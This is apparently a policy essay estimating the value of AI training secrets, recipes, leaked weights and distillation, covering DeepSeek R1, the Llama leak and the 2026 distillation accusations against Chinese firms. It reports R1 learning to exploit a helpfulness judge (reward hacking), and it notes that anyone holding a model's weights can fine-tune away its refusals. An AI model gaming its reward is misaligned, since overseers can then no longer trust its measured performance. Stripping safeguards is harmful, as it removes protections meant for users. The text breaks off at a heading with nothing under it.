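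Gundlach and colleagues' estimate also fits the historical record less closely than they report. They compare their 3,360-fold gain with the historical 22,000-fold gain and find a remaining gap of 6.5-fold. But their estimate covers 2012 to 2023, while the historical figure starts in 2014. If the compute required had halved every eight months for all eleven years, the gain would be about 93,000-fold and the gap about 28-fold.

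Better data may explain much of the gap. Epoch AI thinks data quality and scale dependence both matter, but notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which scale dependence can't easily explain. Still, some methods helped large runs more than small ones within the range of the experiments, so that finding doesn't depend on the extrapolation.

It is less clear whether this will remain true. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they were planning large runs. Researchers with a fixed amount of compute might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. If so, a company short of chips would gain less from a large rival's secrets than from the work of others with the same shortage.

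### What 18 months of secrets are worth

Suppose a rival's methods are 18 months behind a leading developer's, and that efficiency grows threefold a year. The leader's improvements over that period are worth

3^1.5 ≈ 5.2

times the rival's compute. Some of them will be public already, and the rival can use those without stealing anything. If half the gain in logarithms is public, the public and secret parts are each worth √5.2, or about 2.3, because 2.3 × 2.3 ≈ 5.2. Stealing the secrets would give the rival the effect of 2.3 times as many chips. Alternatively, it could train the same model as before with 56% less compute.

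The even split is an assumption, but some evidence supports it. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effects of compute, progress shared by the whole field, and lasting differences between developers. Shared progress was worth a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. For smaller models that reach a fixed level of performance with little compute, shared and company-specific techniques contributed about equally.

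However, "company-specific" covers everything that makes one developer's models consistently better for their compute, including its data, teacher models and the skill of its engineers, not only what it keeps secret. The estimates also vary enormously. They put DeepSeek at 2.3 times the compute efficiency of small developers and Microsoft at about 60 times. Microsoft is known for small models trained heavily on synthetic data, so its figure is probably a poor measure of what a thief could learn from its training code.

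The yearly rate matters even more than the split:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | All improvements over 18 months | Secret half |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| 6-fold | 15 | 3.8 |
| 10-fold | 32 | 5.6 |
| 20-fold | 89 | 9.5 |

The last row is there mainly for comparison, since a catch-up rate includes gains that no stolen method would provide.

The result changes again if the multiplier depends on the recipient's training compute, C. Suppose the secrets give a multiplier of 2.3 to a developer that trains with 10²⁵ FLOP, and that two other recipients have a hundredth of that compute and ten times as much. The middle column below assumes that the multiplier grows as C^0.1, an invented exponent. The last column uses C^0.33, as in the move from LSTMs to transformers.

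| Recipient's compute | Same gain at every scale | Mild scale dependence | Strong scale dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.3 | 2.9 | 4.9 |

A value below 1 means that the small recipient would do better with its old methods. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse and large ones better. The strong case is probably too strong for an ordinary 18 months, because the transformer was the largest change of its decade. But if a theft included the next change of that size, the results would be closer to those in the last column than those in the first.

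Even with the same multiplier for everyone, a 56% cut in compute saves $5.6m on a $10m run and $560m on a $1bn run.

### Substitute or complement?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that algorithmic secrets would matter more than a chip cluster 10 or 100 times larger. On that view, a country short of chips could make up for the shortage by stealing methods, and protecting methods should take priority over almost everything else.

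The estimates above allow a rough check. This is how far ahead a leader's methods would have to be for the secret half of its improvements to equal a larger cluster:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | To equal 10 times the chips | To equal 100 times the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 4 years |
| 20-fold | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |

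If every improvement stayed secret, the times would halve, and at a threefold improvement per year the claim would need a lead of about two years for the smaller cluster and four for the larger. Those are long leads in this field, since Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that an insight's advantage can last only weeks. The claim is much easier to believe if the improvement is tenfold per year or if a single discovery brings a large gain.

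A single discovery can produce a gain that large. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the gain from the first reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models also cost much more to run. A rival that had known the technique in advance would have had the equivalent of Aschenbrenner's smaller cluster, so the secret was worth about as much as he claimed. But it did not keep that value for long. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1, the first of these models, within months and with less training compute.

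*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Pilz, Heim and Brown, distinguishes an access effect from a performance effect. The access effect is that better efficiency makes an existing ability cheaper, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that developers can build more capable models with the compute they already have, and the developer with the most compute can build the most capable one. If efficiency triples in a year, a model that cost $100m to train costs $33m, so a company with $35m can build it. The company that spent $100m can spend it again and get three times as much effective compute.

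Suppose a leader has 10²⁶ FLOP and a rival has 10²⁵. If the leader's secret methods multiply its effective compute by 2.3, it has 23 times the rival's effective compute. If the rival steals those methods, the lead falls to 10 times, which is the gap in chips, and stealing more methods can't reduce it further. With the mild scale dependence from the earlier table, theft cuts the lead from 29 times to about 13, so the leader stays further ahead than its chips alone would put it.

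Mertens and colleagues' results support this view for the most capable models. They find that compute explains 80% to 90% of those models' performance, and conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute. But compute at the frontier grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period they studied, which makes the effect of almost any secret look small by comparison. If two rivals' chips differ by only a factor of three, a secret equivalent to 2.3 times as much compute could nearly close the gap. The data also end in March 2025, before most of the recent progress in reasoning models.

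Better methods replace compute much more readily below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold over the same period. Anyone who wants one particular ability rather than the best model is likewise aiming at a fixed target while methods improve.

The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions. A government that fears a specific ability, such as help with making a biological weapon, should treat algorithmic secrets as a substitute for chips, because each secret lowers the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A government that mainly wants its own companies to stay ahead has less to fear from a stolen method, as long as those companies keep a large lead in compute and the method isn't as big an advance as the transformer.

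## Training recipes as a substitute for research spending

A training recipe combines dozens of algorithmic insights in one model and includes the exact settings that make them work together. It mainly saves its recipient from having to search for that combination.

Companies and universities have published many of the techniques used in training recipes. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pretraining techniques found in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. These estimates give a rough idea of how much compute it took to develop several stages of a recipe.

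### What a recipe contains

A recipe starts by specifying which data sources to use, how to filter them and in what proportions to mix them. To choose between two filters, a developer can train a small model on the output of each and keep the filter that produces the better-scoring model. The recipient skips these experiments, which vary widely in how much compute they use. According to Barnett, the paper behind byte-pair encoding, a common way of cutting text into tokens, used 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while a study behind the practice of ending pretraining on high-quality data used 1.25 × 10²³, about 14,000 times as much. A recipient who gets only the list of sources still has to collect the text.

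The owner of an architecture pays for the ablations used to design it. The experiments for the original transformer paper took only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while DeepSeek's experiments on a form of attention that makes inference cheaper took 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP. A recipient who copies the final design does not have to train the rejected versions.

Many settings can't be copied from a small model to a large one. The best learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) can change with the model's size, and a full-size run is too expensive to repeat with ten different values. Developers therefore train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to full size. The Chinchilla experiments on model size and data took 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, and Meta's own version for Llama 3 took 6.6 × 10²². A recipient with as much compute as the owner can use the final values directly, but one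 with a tenth of the compute also needs the curve to find the right values for its own model.

The recipe also specifies how precisely the chips store each number. Using 8 bits instead of 16 speeds up the arithmetic, but rounding errors can ruin a run, so the developer has to train comparable models at both precisions. One study of 8-bit training used 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP. A method for dividing a model across thousands of chips can be tested in a few training steps, because the result should be the same however the chips share the calculation, but the developer needs all the chips at once. For one such method, Barnett lists hardware as fast as about 480 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The recipient skips this engineering only if its chips and network are similar to the developer's.

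In post-training, the recipe covers example answers, reinforcement-learning tasks and the rules for rewarding the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, includes a setting that DeepSeek learned by seeing training runs go wrong. The model's last round of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek waited until the final 400 steps to use rewards from a model that judges helpfulness. With more steps of these rewards, R1 learned to exploit the judging model's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. In one run, the reward kept rising while R1 got worse at programming problems. Developers who know the 400-step figure can avoid repeating those runs.

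A private recipe would probably also include the owner's record of failures. DeepSeek published part of its record. It gave up on rewarding individual reasoning steps because steps are hard to define and to judge, and because the model would learn to exploit whatever judged them. It also gave up on tree search, in which a model explores many partial answers and a second model picks the promising ones. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), one reason was that the second model was hard to train.

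Such notes can mislead, however. DeepSeek warned that its failures didn't prove the approaches were hopeless, and *DeepSearch* (2025) later built a training method around one of them, tree search. DeepSeek also reported that reinforcement learning had failed on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, and recommended larger ones. But the same paper describes a success with a different 7-billion-weight model, Qwen2-Math-7B. That model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, compared with 7.9% for the version fine-tuned by its own developer. A rival that followed the recommendation would have bought more compute than it needed.

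### What the published ingredients cost to discover

Barnett chose Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because they were among the best open-weight models at release and their developers had described the training in detail. He listed the techniques the developers had used, based on the technical reports for these models and three predecessors. For each technique, he found the original paper and added up the compute used to train every model in it, including ablations. He also recorded the peak speed of the hardware.

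Nine of the 36 techniques needed a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Grouping the figures in his appendix shows how uneven the rest are:

| Compute in the original paper | Techniques | Share of total compute |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 9 | About 0% |
| Under 10²¹ FLOP | 9 | 0.2% |
| 10²¹ to 10²³ FLOP | 11 | 21% |
| Over 10²³ FLOP | 7 | 79% |

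The median is about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and all 36 techniques total about 1.5 × 10²⁴. That is less than half the compute of DeepSeek-V3's final run, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (it uses 37 billion weights on each of 14.8 trillion tokens). At the same cost per FLOP as that $5.6m run, the median technique would cost about $2,000 and all 36 about $2.5m.

This seems to contradict the company accounts, in which final runs take only 10% to 23% of research compute. The likely explanation is that Barnett counted only published experiments. He left out failed attempts, earlier work that each paper built on, and most of the later checks that a technique still works at scale. The papers also don't include the work of making 36 techniques run together. Company budgets also cover post-training and other models, so the gap doesn't measure the value of a recipe. But it suggests that most of the work a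 private recipe saves never appears in a paper.

Barnett mainly asked whether governments could slow this kind of research by capping compute. He found that about half of the techniques would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with only eight H100s. He concluded that neither caps alone nor American export controls on chips are likely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Researchers under a cap would also use compute more efficiently, so even fewer techniques might be lost.

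A count of techniques treats them all as equally important, though. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the historical gain in efficiency to two discoveries, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling. The transformer experiments would have fit under the GPT-2 cap, but the Chinchilla experiments would have far exceeded it. A cap that blocks half the techniques could therefore block much more or much less than half the progress.

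Among techniques that needed more than negligible compute, the requirement also rose about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and a compute cap that would have done little in the past could start to matter. The cap would also make a stolen recipe more valuable, because the recipient could no longer run the compute-intensive experiments itself.

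### What DeepSeek disclosed about R1

DeepSeek released R1's weights under a permissive licence on 20 January 2025. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written within weeks of the release, DeepSeek had explained more of the training process than was usual but had not released the training data.

The central disclosure was that a strong base model could learn to reason from very simple rewards. In its first experiment, R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave the model questions with known answers and had it write 16 answers to each. A program then checked whether the final answer was right and whether the format was correct. The training method, called GRPO, turned the rewards into a score for each answer:

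score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and all 16 have the right format. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. An older method, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO saves the compute that second model would use. But the model learns nothing from a question if all 16 answers are right or all 16 are wrong, so the questions have to be ones it gets right only some of the time.

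R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek built R1 in more stages. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) noted that, by May 2025, DeepSeek had released neither the training data nor the settings for its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A longer version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper later supplied many of the settings, including learning rates, batch sizes and the number of steps. It also gives the number of questions of each type, such as 26,000 in mathematics, and describes how DeepSeek collected them, but includes only a few examples.

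According to the longer version, training R1-Zero and R1 and creating the fine-tuning data took 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. Like the $5.6m for DeepSeek-V3, this is roughly the cost for a developer that already has the recipe. It excludes the cost of the base model and of DeepSeek's earlier experiments on a smaller model.

### Reproductions by reinforcement learning

Other groups quickly began reproducing R1. In April 2025, *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) listed several such projects, including Hugging Face's Open-R1, which aimed to rebuild the whole pipeline in public.

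The most useful test of the recipe came in March, about two months after the release. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. The resulting model did better on three benchmarks than the version DeepSeek had trained from the same base model with its own method. Hu's team used PPO instead of GRPO and dropped the reward for correct formatting, so these parts of DeepSeek's recipe were optional. The team released its code, data, settings and weights.

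Hu and colleagues also claimed to need only a tenth of the training steps, but DeepSeek's longer paper makes that comparison look much less impressive. DeepSeek used 512 answers per step for a little over 10,000 steps, or about 5 million answers. Hu's team used 8,192 per step for 1,200 steps, or nearly 10 million. Answers vary in length, so these totals don't settle which run used more compute, but they give no reason to think Hu's team used only a tenth as much.

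A training secret can lose its value quickly if another team discovers it independently. Many programs set PPO's λ parameter to 0.95 by default. DeepSeek found that PPO performed much worse than GRPO with this setting, and that changing it to 1.0 nearly closed the gap. Hu's team also settled on 1.0, apparently through their own experiments.

None of this work rebuilt R1 itself, which has 671 billion weights. The independent reinforcement-learning projects in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison all started from models with 32 billion weights or fewer. Some, such as DeepScaleR and Skywork-OR1, started from small models that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs, so they inherited part of the ability they were trying to reproduce. Larger attempts came later. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied the R1-Zero approach to a model with a trillion weights in July 2026.

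The choice of base model also made the recipe look easier to copy than it may be. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the Qwen2.5 models used in most reproductions could follow instructions and reflect on their own answers before any reinforcement learning. It tested ten base models from several families and found that they learned in clearly different ways. Someone who applied the R1 recipe to a weaker base model might therefore have gained much less from it.

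### Reproductions that copied R1's outputs

Many projects described as reproductions skipped reinforcement learning and fine-tuned a model on answers that R1 had written, which is distillation. This required access to R1 but not DeepSeek's recipe. Here are three of them, s1K-1.1, OpenThoughts and Light-R1, alongside DeepSeek's own two experiments and Open-Reasoner-Zero. All six used versions of the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5, but the first three started from one that Alibaba had already fine-tuned.

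| Project | Method | Training material | 2024 AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reinforcement learning | Mathematics, code and science questions | 47.0% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 129,000 questions | Above 47.0% |
| s1K-1.1 | Copying outputs | 1,000 examples | 56.7% |
| OpenThoughts | Copying outputs | 114,000 examples | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek | Copying outputs | 800,000 examples | 72.6% |
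| Light-R1 | Copying outputs | About 79,000 examples | 73.0% |

Copying gave better results, and it usually takes far less compute. *DeepTrans* (2025), a translation project, used both methods on one model. Fine-tuning on 4,000 of R1's translations took about one chip-hour, and the reinforcement learning that followed took about 2,000. The ratio shows the difference in scale, but not how much compute each method would need to reach the same result, because the two stages did different jobs.

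The copies' scores may be inflated. Of the datasets Zhang and colleagues reviewed, only two had reports describing proper removal of benchmark questions from the training data. Light-R1, one of the two, scored 64.3% on the 2025 AIME, while OpenThoughts, which was not among them, dropped to 49.3%.

Only the reinforcement-learning projects help estimate what the recipe is worth. They suggest that DeepSeek's most valuable disclosure was that simple right-or-wrong rewards are enough, because outsiders could work out much of the rest within months.

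### Fully documented models

DeepSeek released R1's weights without the training data, but some smaller developers publish nearly everything. *Puro-2B* (2026) uses the term "open-recipe" for a release that includes the weights, the data or a way to rebuild it, the code, and enough detail to repeat the training. One example is SmolLM3, a 2025 model from Hugging Face with 3 billion weights and a public data mixture and training configuration. SmolLM3 matches or beats several open-weight models of similar size on some of the tests in *Puro-2B*.

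Anyone can run or fine-tune R1, but SmolLM3's extra documentation also lets a researcher change one filter, repeat the training and see what the filter contributed. A small group may be unable to afford even one full repeat. *Puro-2B* tries to make training affordable by using consumer graphics cards to train a small model for under $5,090.

Researchers can also publish a recipe without the weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) released the weights of 16 transformers but only the recipes and results for another 48 models of a different type, so anyone who wants one of those 48 has to retrain it.

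### Are reinforcement-learning environments recipe, data or product?

A reinforcement-learning environment consists of a task, a setting in which the model can act, and a verifier that checks whether the model succeeded. *DeepSeek-R1* names hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute as the keys to teaching a model to reason, and the first two are parts of an environment.

DeepSeek's programming tasks show why environments are hard to classify as either recipe or data. The problems came from public competition sites, but the tests that decide whether a program works were secret. DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generated new tests. It then discarded any test that known correct solutions failed and kept those that caught known incorrect ones. The instructions for this process are part of a recipe, while the finished problems and tests are data. A recipient with the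 data can start training at once, but one with only the instructions must first generate and check the tests.

The word "product" describes how an environment's owner makes money from it, so a product can also be data or a recipe. Whether an environment is a product does affect how much a rival saves by obtaining it, because a rival that could have licensed the environment saves at most the fee and the cost of any delay.

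Whether environments and curated data are CTAs in the narrow sense depends partly on how closely they fit one model. A general collection of mathematics problems can be used to train almost any model, and Zhang and colleagues list 16 public datasets for reinforcement learning. Hu's team also selected about 13,000 questions that their own 32-billion-weight model had answered correctly in fewer than 4 of 64 attempts. That selection fits one model at one stage of its training, so it is closer to what NSM-25 describes. It is probably also less useful to anyone else, because many of the questions would be too easy for a stronger model, and a weaker one might never answer them correctly.

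### Is more of the recipe becoming secret?

There seems to be no good measure of how much the secret share of recipes has grown, though people often claim that the leading laboratories publish less than they used to. *Puro-2B* describes the leading systems, as of August 2026, as either closed or released without the data and recipe needed to rebuild them. Neither that description nor Mertens and colleagues' even split between shared and company-specific techniques shows whether the secret share has changed over time.

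Barnett's list can't show the trend either, because he could include only published techniques. DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 he found in DeepSeek-V3, so most of the model's known techniques came from elsewhere. Of the 36 techniques on the list, 29 came from companies and only seven from universities, so outsiders would notice if companies stopped publishing.

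## Model weights, and copying a model through its outputs

Weights are the clearest case of a CTA because they are the product of all the developer's experiments, data work and final training run. Anyone who has them pays only for inference and any further training.

Adapting a model usually costs much less than building one. DeepSeek spent about $294,000 on compute to turn its V3 base model into R1, roughly 5% of the $5.6m it reported for V3's final training run. A company with V3's weights and R1's training method would have needed to spend only about $294,000. Anyone who has a model's weights can also fine-tune away the refusals its developer trained into it, and the developer cannot see or stop this.

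### What weights reveal and what they leave out

An engineer can work out how many layers a model has, how wide they are and how many tokens are in its vocabulary from the dimensions of the tables of numbers in its weight file. The file contains almost nothing about how the model was trained. It doesn't record the learning rate, the data mixture or the runs that the developer abandoned, and many different training recipes could have produced an equally good model.

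R1 is a good test of this because anyone could download its weights. Hu's team still had to find a good value of λ for itself. Outsiders know that DeepSeek held back its helpfulness rewards until the last 400 steps of training only because DeepSeek disclosed it, and they could not have learned it from the weights.

Weights do contain some of the training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) found that one of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised a few famous books almost whole, including the first Harry Potter novel. But even the largest models tested had not memorised most of the books. Someone who stole the weights might learn that a certain book was in the training data, but would still lack most of the dataset.

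The invented example from earlier illustrates Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' contrast between owning one model and being able to build many. The weights save the rival $1,000m once. If costs double while the recipe loses half its usefulness, the recipe saves $630m in each of two years, or $1,260m in total. But the rival has to pay for final runs of $100m and then $200m to get those savings. If it can't afford the first run, the weights are worth more to it however long the recipe lasts.

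The comparison slightly understates the value of the weights, since they can also help in building the next model. Whoever holds them can continue training from them instead of starting with random numbers, or use the old model to generate training data for the new one. This advantage shrinks as better open-weight models appear.

### The Llama leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. It published code for running them and a paper that described the architecture, the data sources and the main settings. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that prohibited commercial use. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and copies spread quickly.

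Meta's paper gives enough detail to estimate roughly what the file cost to produce. The four final runs took about 1.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's A100. Meta also reported using 2,048 of these chips for around five months to develop the models, or about 7.4 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the final runs cost $3.5m and the whole project $15m, before salaries. The final runs' share, 24%, is close to MiniMax's.

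Much of the recipe was already public, so the leak also gives some idea of what weights add to a recipe. By mid-March a programmer had the smallest model running on a laptop after rounding its weights to 4 bits each, which shrinks 7 billion of them from 14 GB to about 3.5 GB. People who wanted a similar model without Meta's licence had to train it. OpenLLaMA, a project by researchers at Berkeley, used a public reconstruction of Meta's dataset and had released versions with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights by June, but it didn't attempt the 65-billion-weight model. The weights gave people a working model within days, while training one from the recipe took months and a lot of chips.

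But few of the people who downloaded the leaked file can have saved anything close to $15m. Researchers could have applied to Meta for access and waited, hobbyists would never have spent that much, and a company that built a product on the file would have risked a lawsuit. In July, less than five months after the leak, Meta let anyone download Llama 2, a better model, under a licence that allowed most commercial uses, and the leaked weights lost most of their remaining value.

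Weights that a developer releases publicly, like Llama 2's, still meet NSM-25's definition of a CTA. A private copy would save a rival most of the cost of building a comparable model, but only until the release, when the rival can download the weights anyway. The release is itself the transfer, so calling the model a CTA is useful mainly while the developer is still deciding whether to release it.

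Such transfers also benefit American companies. China's Ministry of Commerce says that nearly 200 American start-ups urged their government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

### How one model learns from another's outputs

A developer that can't get a model's weights may still be able to learn from what the model writes. In the simplest kind of distillation, the student model learns to predict the teacher model's written answers, one token at a time. For each token,

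loss = −log p

where p is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. If p was 0.1, the loss is 2.3. Training pushes p up, and at 0.5 the loss is down to 0.7.

Someone who holds the teacher's weights can use a richer version:

loss = −Σ q(v) log p(v)

Here q(v) is the probability the teacher gave to each possible token v. Suppose the teacher gave one word a probability of 70% and another 25%. The written answer contains only the word the teacher picked, while the probabilities also show that the second word was a reasonable choice. The weights therefore provide everything the written outputs do, as well as these probabilities.

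Outputs save the cost of creating data. Suppose a company needs 100,000 worked solutions to hard problems. If specialists charge $50 for each, the set costs $5m. If a teacher model writes 10,000 tokens per solution at $15 per million tokens, it costs $15,000. (These prices are assumptions, and somebody still has to check the answers.)

They also reduce the need for exploration, especially if they include reasoning traces, the steps a model writes down while working out an answer. If a model solves a problem only once in 1,000 attempts, about 98% of the groups of 16 answers used in DeepSeek's reinforcement learning will contain no correct answer, so the model will learn nothing from them. One trace from a teacher model gives it a working solution, because the teacher's owner has already paid for the search.

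The advantage of distillation depends heavily on someone else having already trained the teacher. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained many pairs of teachers and students to find out when distillation is worth it. If a good teacher already existed, distillation beat ordinary training up to a level of compute that rose with the student's size. If they included the compute needed to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training was generally better.

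### How much of the teacher's ability carries over

DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on the same 800,000 examples, most of them generated using R1, and gave the models the same tests as R1.

| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Llama, 70 billion weights | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
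| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |

The 32-billion-weight student got about nine-tenths of R1's score in mathematics with a twentieth of the weights. The smallest student did badly on every test, and its science score was not far above the 25% it would get by guessing. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) reports that models with up to 3 billion weights often learned more from short explanations, or from a weaker teacher, than from a strong model's long explanations.

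These scores overstate how much the students learned from R1, because the students could already do some of the work. Alibaba's fine-tuned version of the 32-billion-weight Qwen scored 26.7% in mathematics and 49.0% in science without training on R1's outputs. Measured from that baseline, DeepSeek's student closed about 86% of the gap to R1 in mathematics but only 58% in science. These percentages are approximate because DeepSeek started from the plain base model, not Alibaba's fine-tuned version. One plausible reason for the difference is that a student can learn a way of working from examples more easily than it can learn thousands of facts that the examples don't mention.

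Researchers had seen a stronger form of this in 2023. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, by Gudibande and colleagues, trained models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the imitations were about as good as ChatGPT, but the imitations had mostly copied its style. On tasks that the training examples didn't cover, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. Later student models have done much better, probably because they started from better base models and learned from reasoning traces.

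Closing the first part of the gap can take very little data and compute. The s1K-1.1 model from the previous section reached 56.7% with 1,000 examples, closing more than half of the gap between 26.7% and R1's score. Training an earlier version on the same questions, with reasoning from a Google model, took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours. DeepSeek's set had 799,000 more examples but raised the score by only another 16 points. The AIME has just 30 questions a year, so a difference of a few points between two models means little.

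A developer can keep improving a model after distilling it. Every student in the table scored below its teacher, but the DeepScaleR project raised the mathematics score of DeepSeek's smallest student from about 29% to 43% by applying reinforcement learning. That is still far below R1's score, though the extra points didn't come from R1's answers. Such gains are a reason to doubt the argument, made by American Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in September 2026, that Chinese companies "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models (quoted in AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026).

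### The accusations of 2026

Most of these experiments used teachers whose owners allowed the copying, but the political argument is about American models whose owners don't. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions to collect outputs. The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train on the outputs of its model, Claude. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the same thing in a letter to two senators.

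| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic thinks the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies on politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, use of tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

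The Alibaba figure covers only 22 April to 5 June 2026 and almost 25,000 accounts (Euronext, 2026), yet it is larger than the other three combined.

The grading in DeepSeek's row is a different use of a teacher. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a list of criteria so that the scores could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. That would save a developer from building its own judging model. MiniMax's campaign is unusual because Anthropic noticed it before MiniMax had released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release.

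Anthropic says it linked each of the February campaigns to a company with high confidence, partly through technical records of the traffic. It describes those records but doesn't reproduce them, so outsiders can't check the counts. Anthropic also has commercial and political interests here. In the Alibaba letter, it asked Congress for tighter limits on chip exports and for penalties on developers caught distilling, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. Those interests are no reason to think it invented the numbers, but an independent count would be stronger evidence.

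On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which added StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies that Anthropic had named. The agencies wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that the agencies made a hedged claim that Beijing was aware, and did not claim that it directed anything.

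The agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. They say Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its models' software engineering and customer service, MiniMax used Claude and Gemini for its M2 model, and StepFun used Claude and GPT-5 models for Step 4's coding abilities. By mid-2026, Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

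The entry on DeepSeek can't be right as written. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before the oldest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7, came out in February 2025. DeepSeek updated both of its models later in 2025, which might account for some of the mismatch. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, both after the period the agencies give. Perhaps the agencies merged evidence about several DeepSeek models, or got the end date wrong. DeepSeek may still have distilled American models, but the list is no use for working out how much the original R1 relied on other companies' models.

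Some of the other details aren't clearly about taking restricted abilities. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model. The agencies also report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and improve its own software. That may have broken Anthropic's terms, but it isn't the same as training a model on Claude's outputs. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges include this programming work, the count overstates the amount of distillation.

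### The replies

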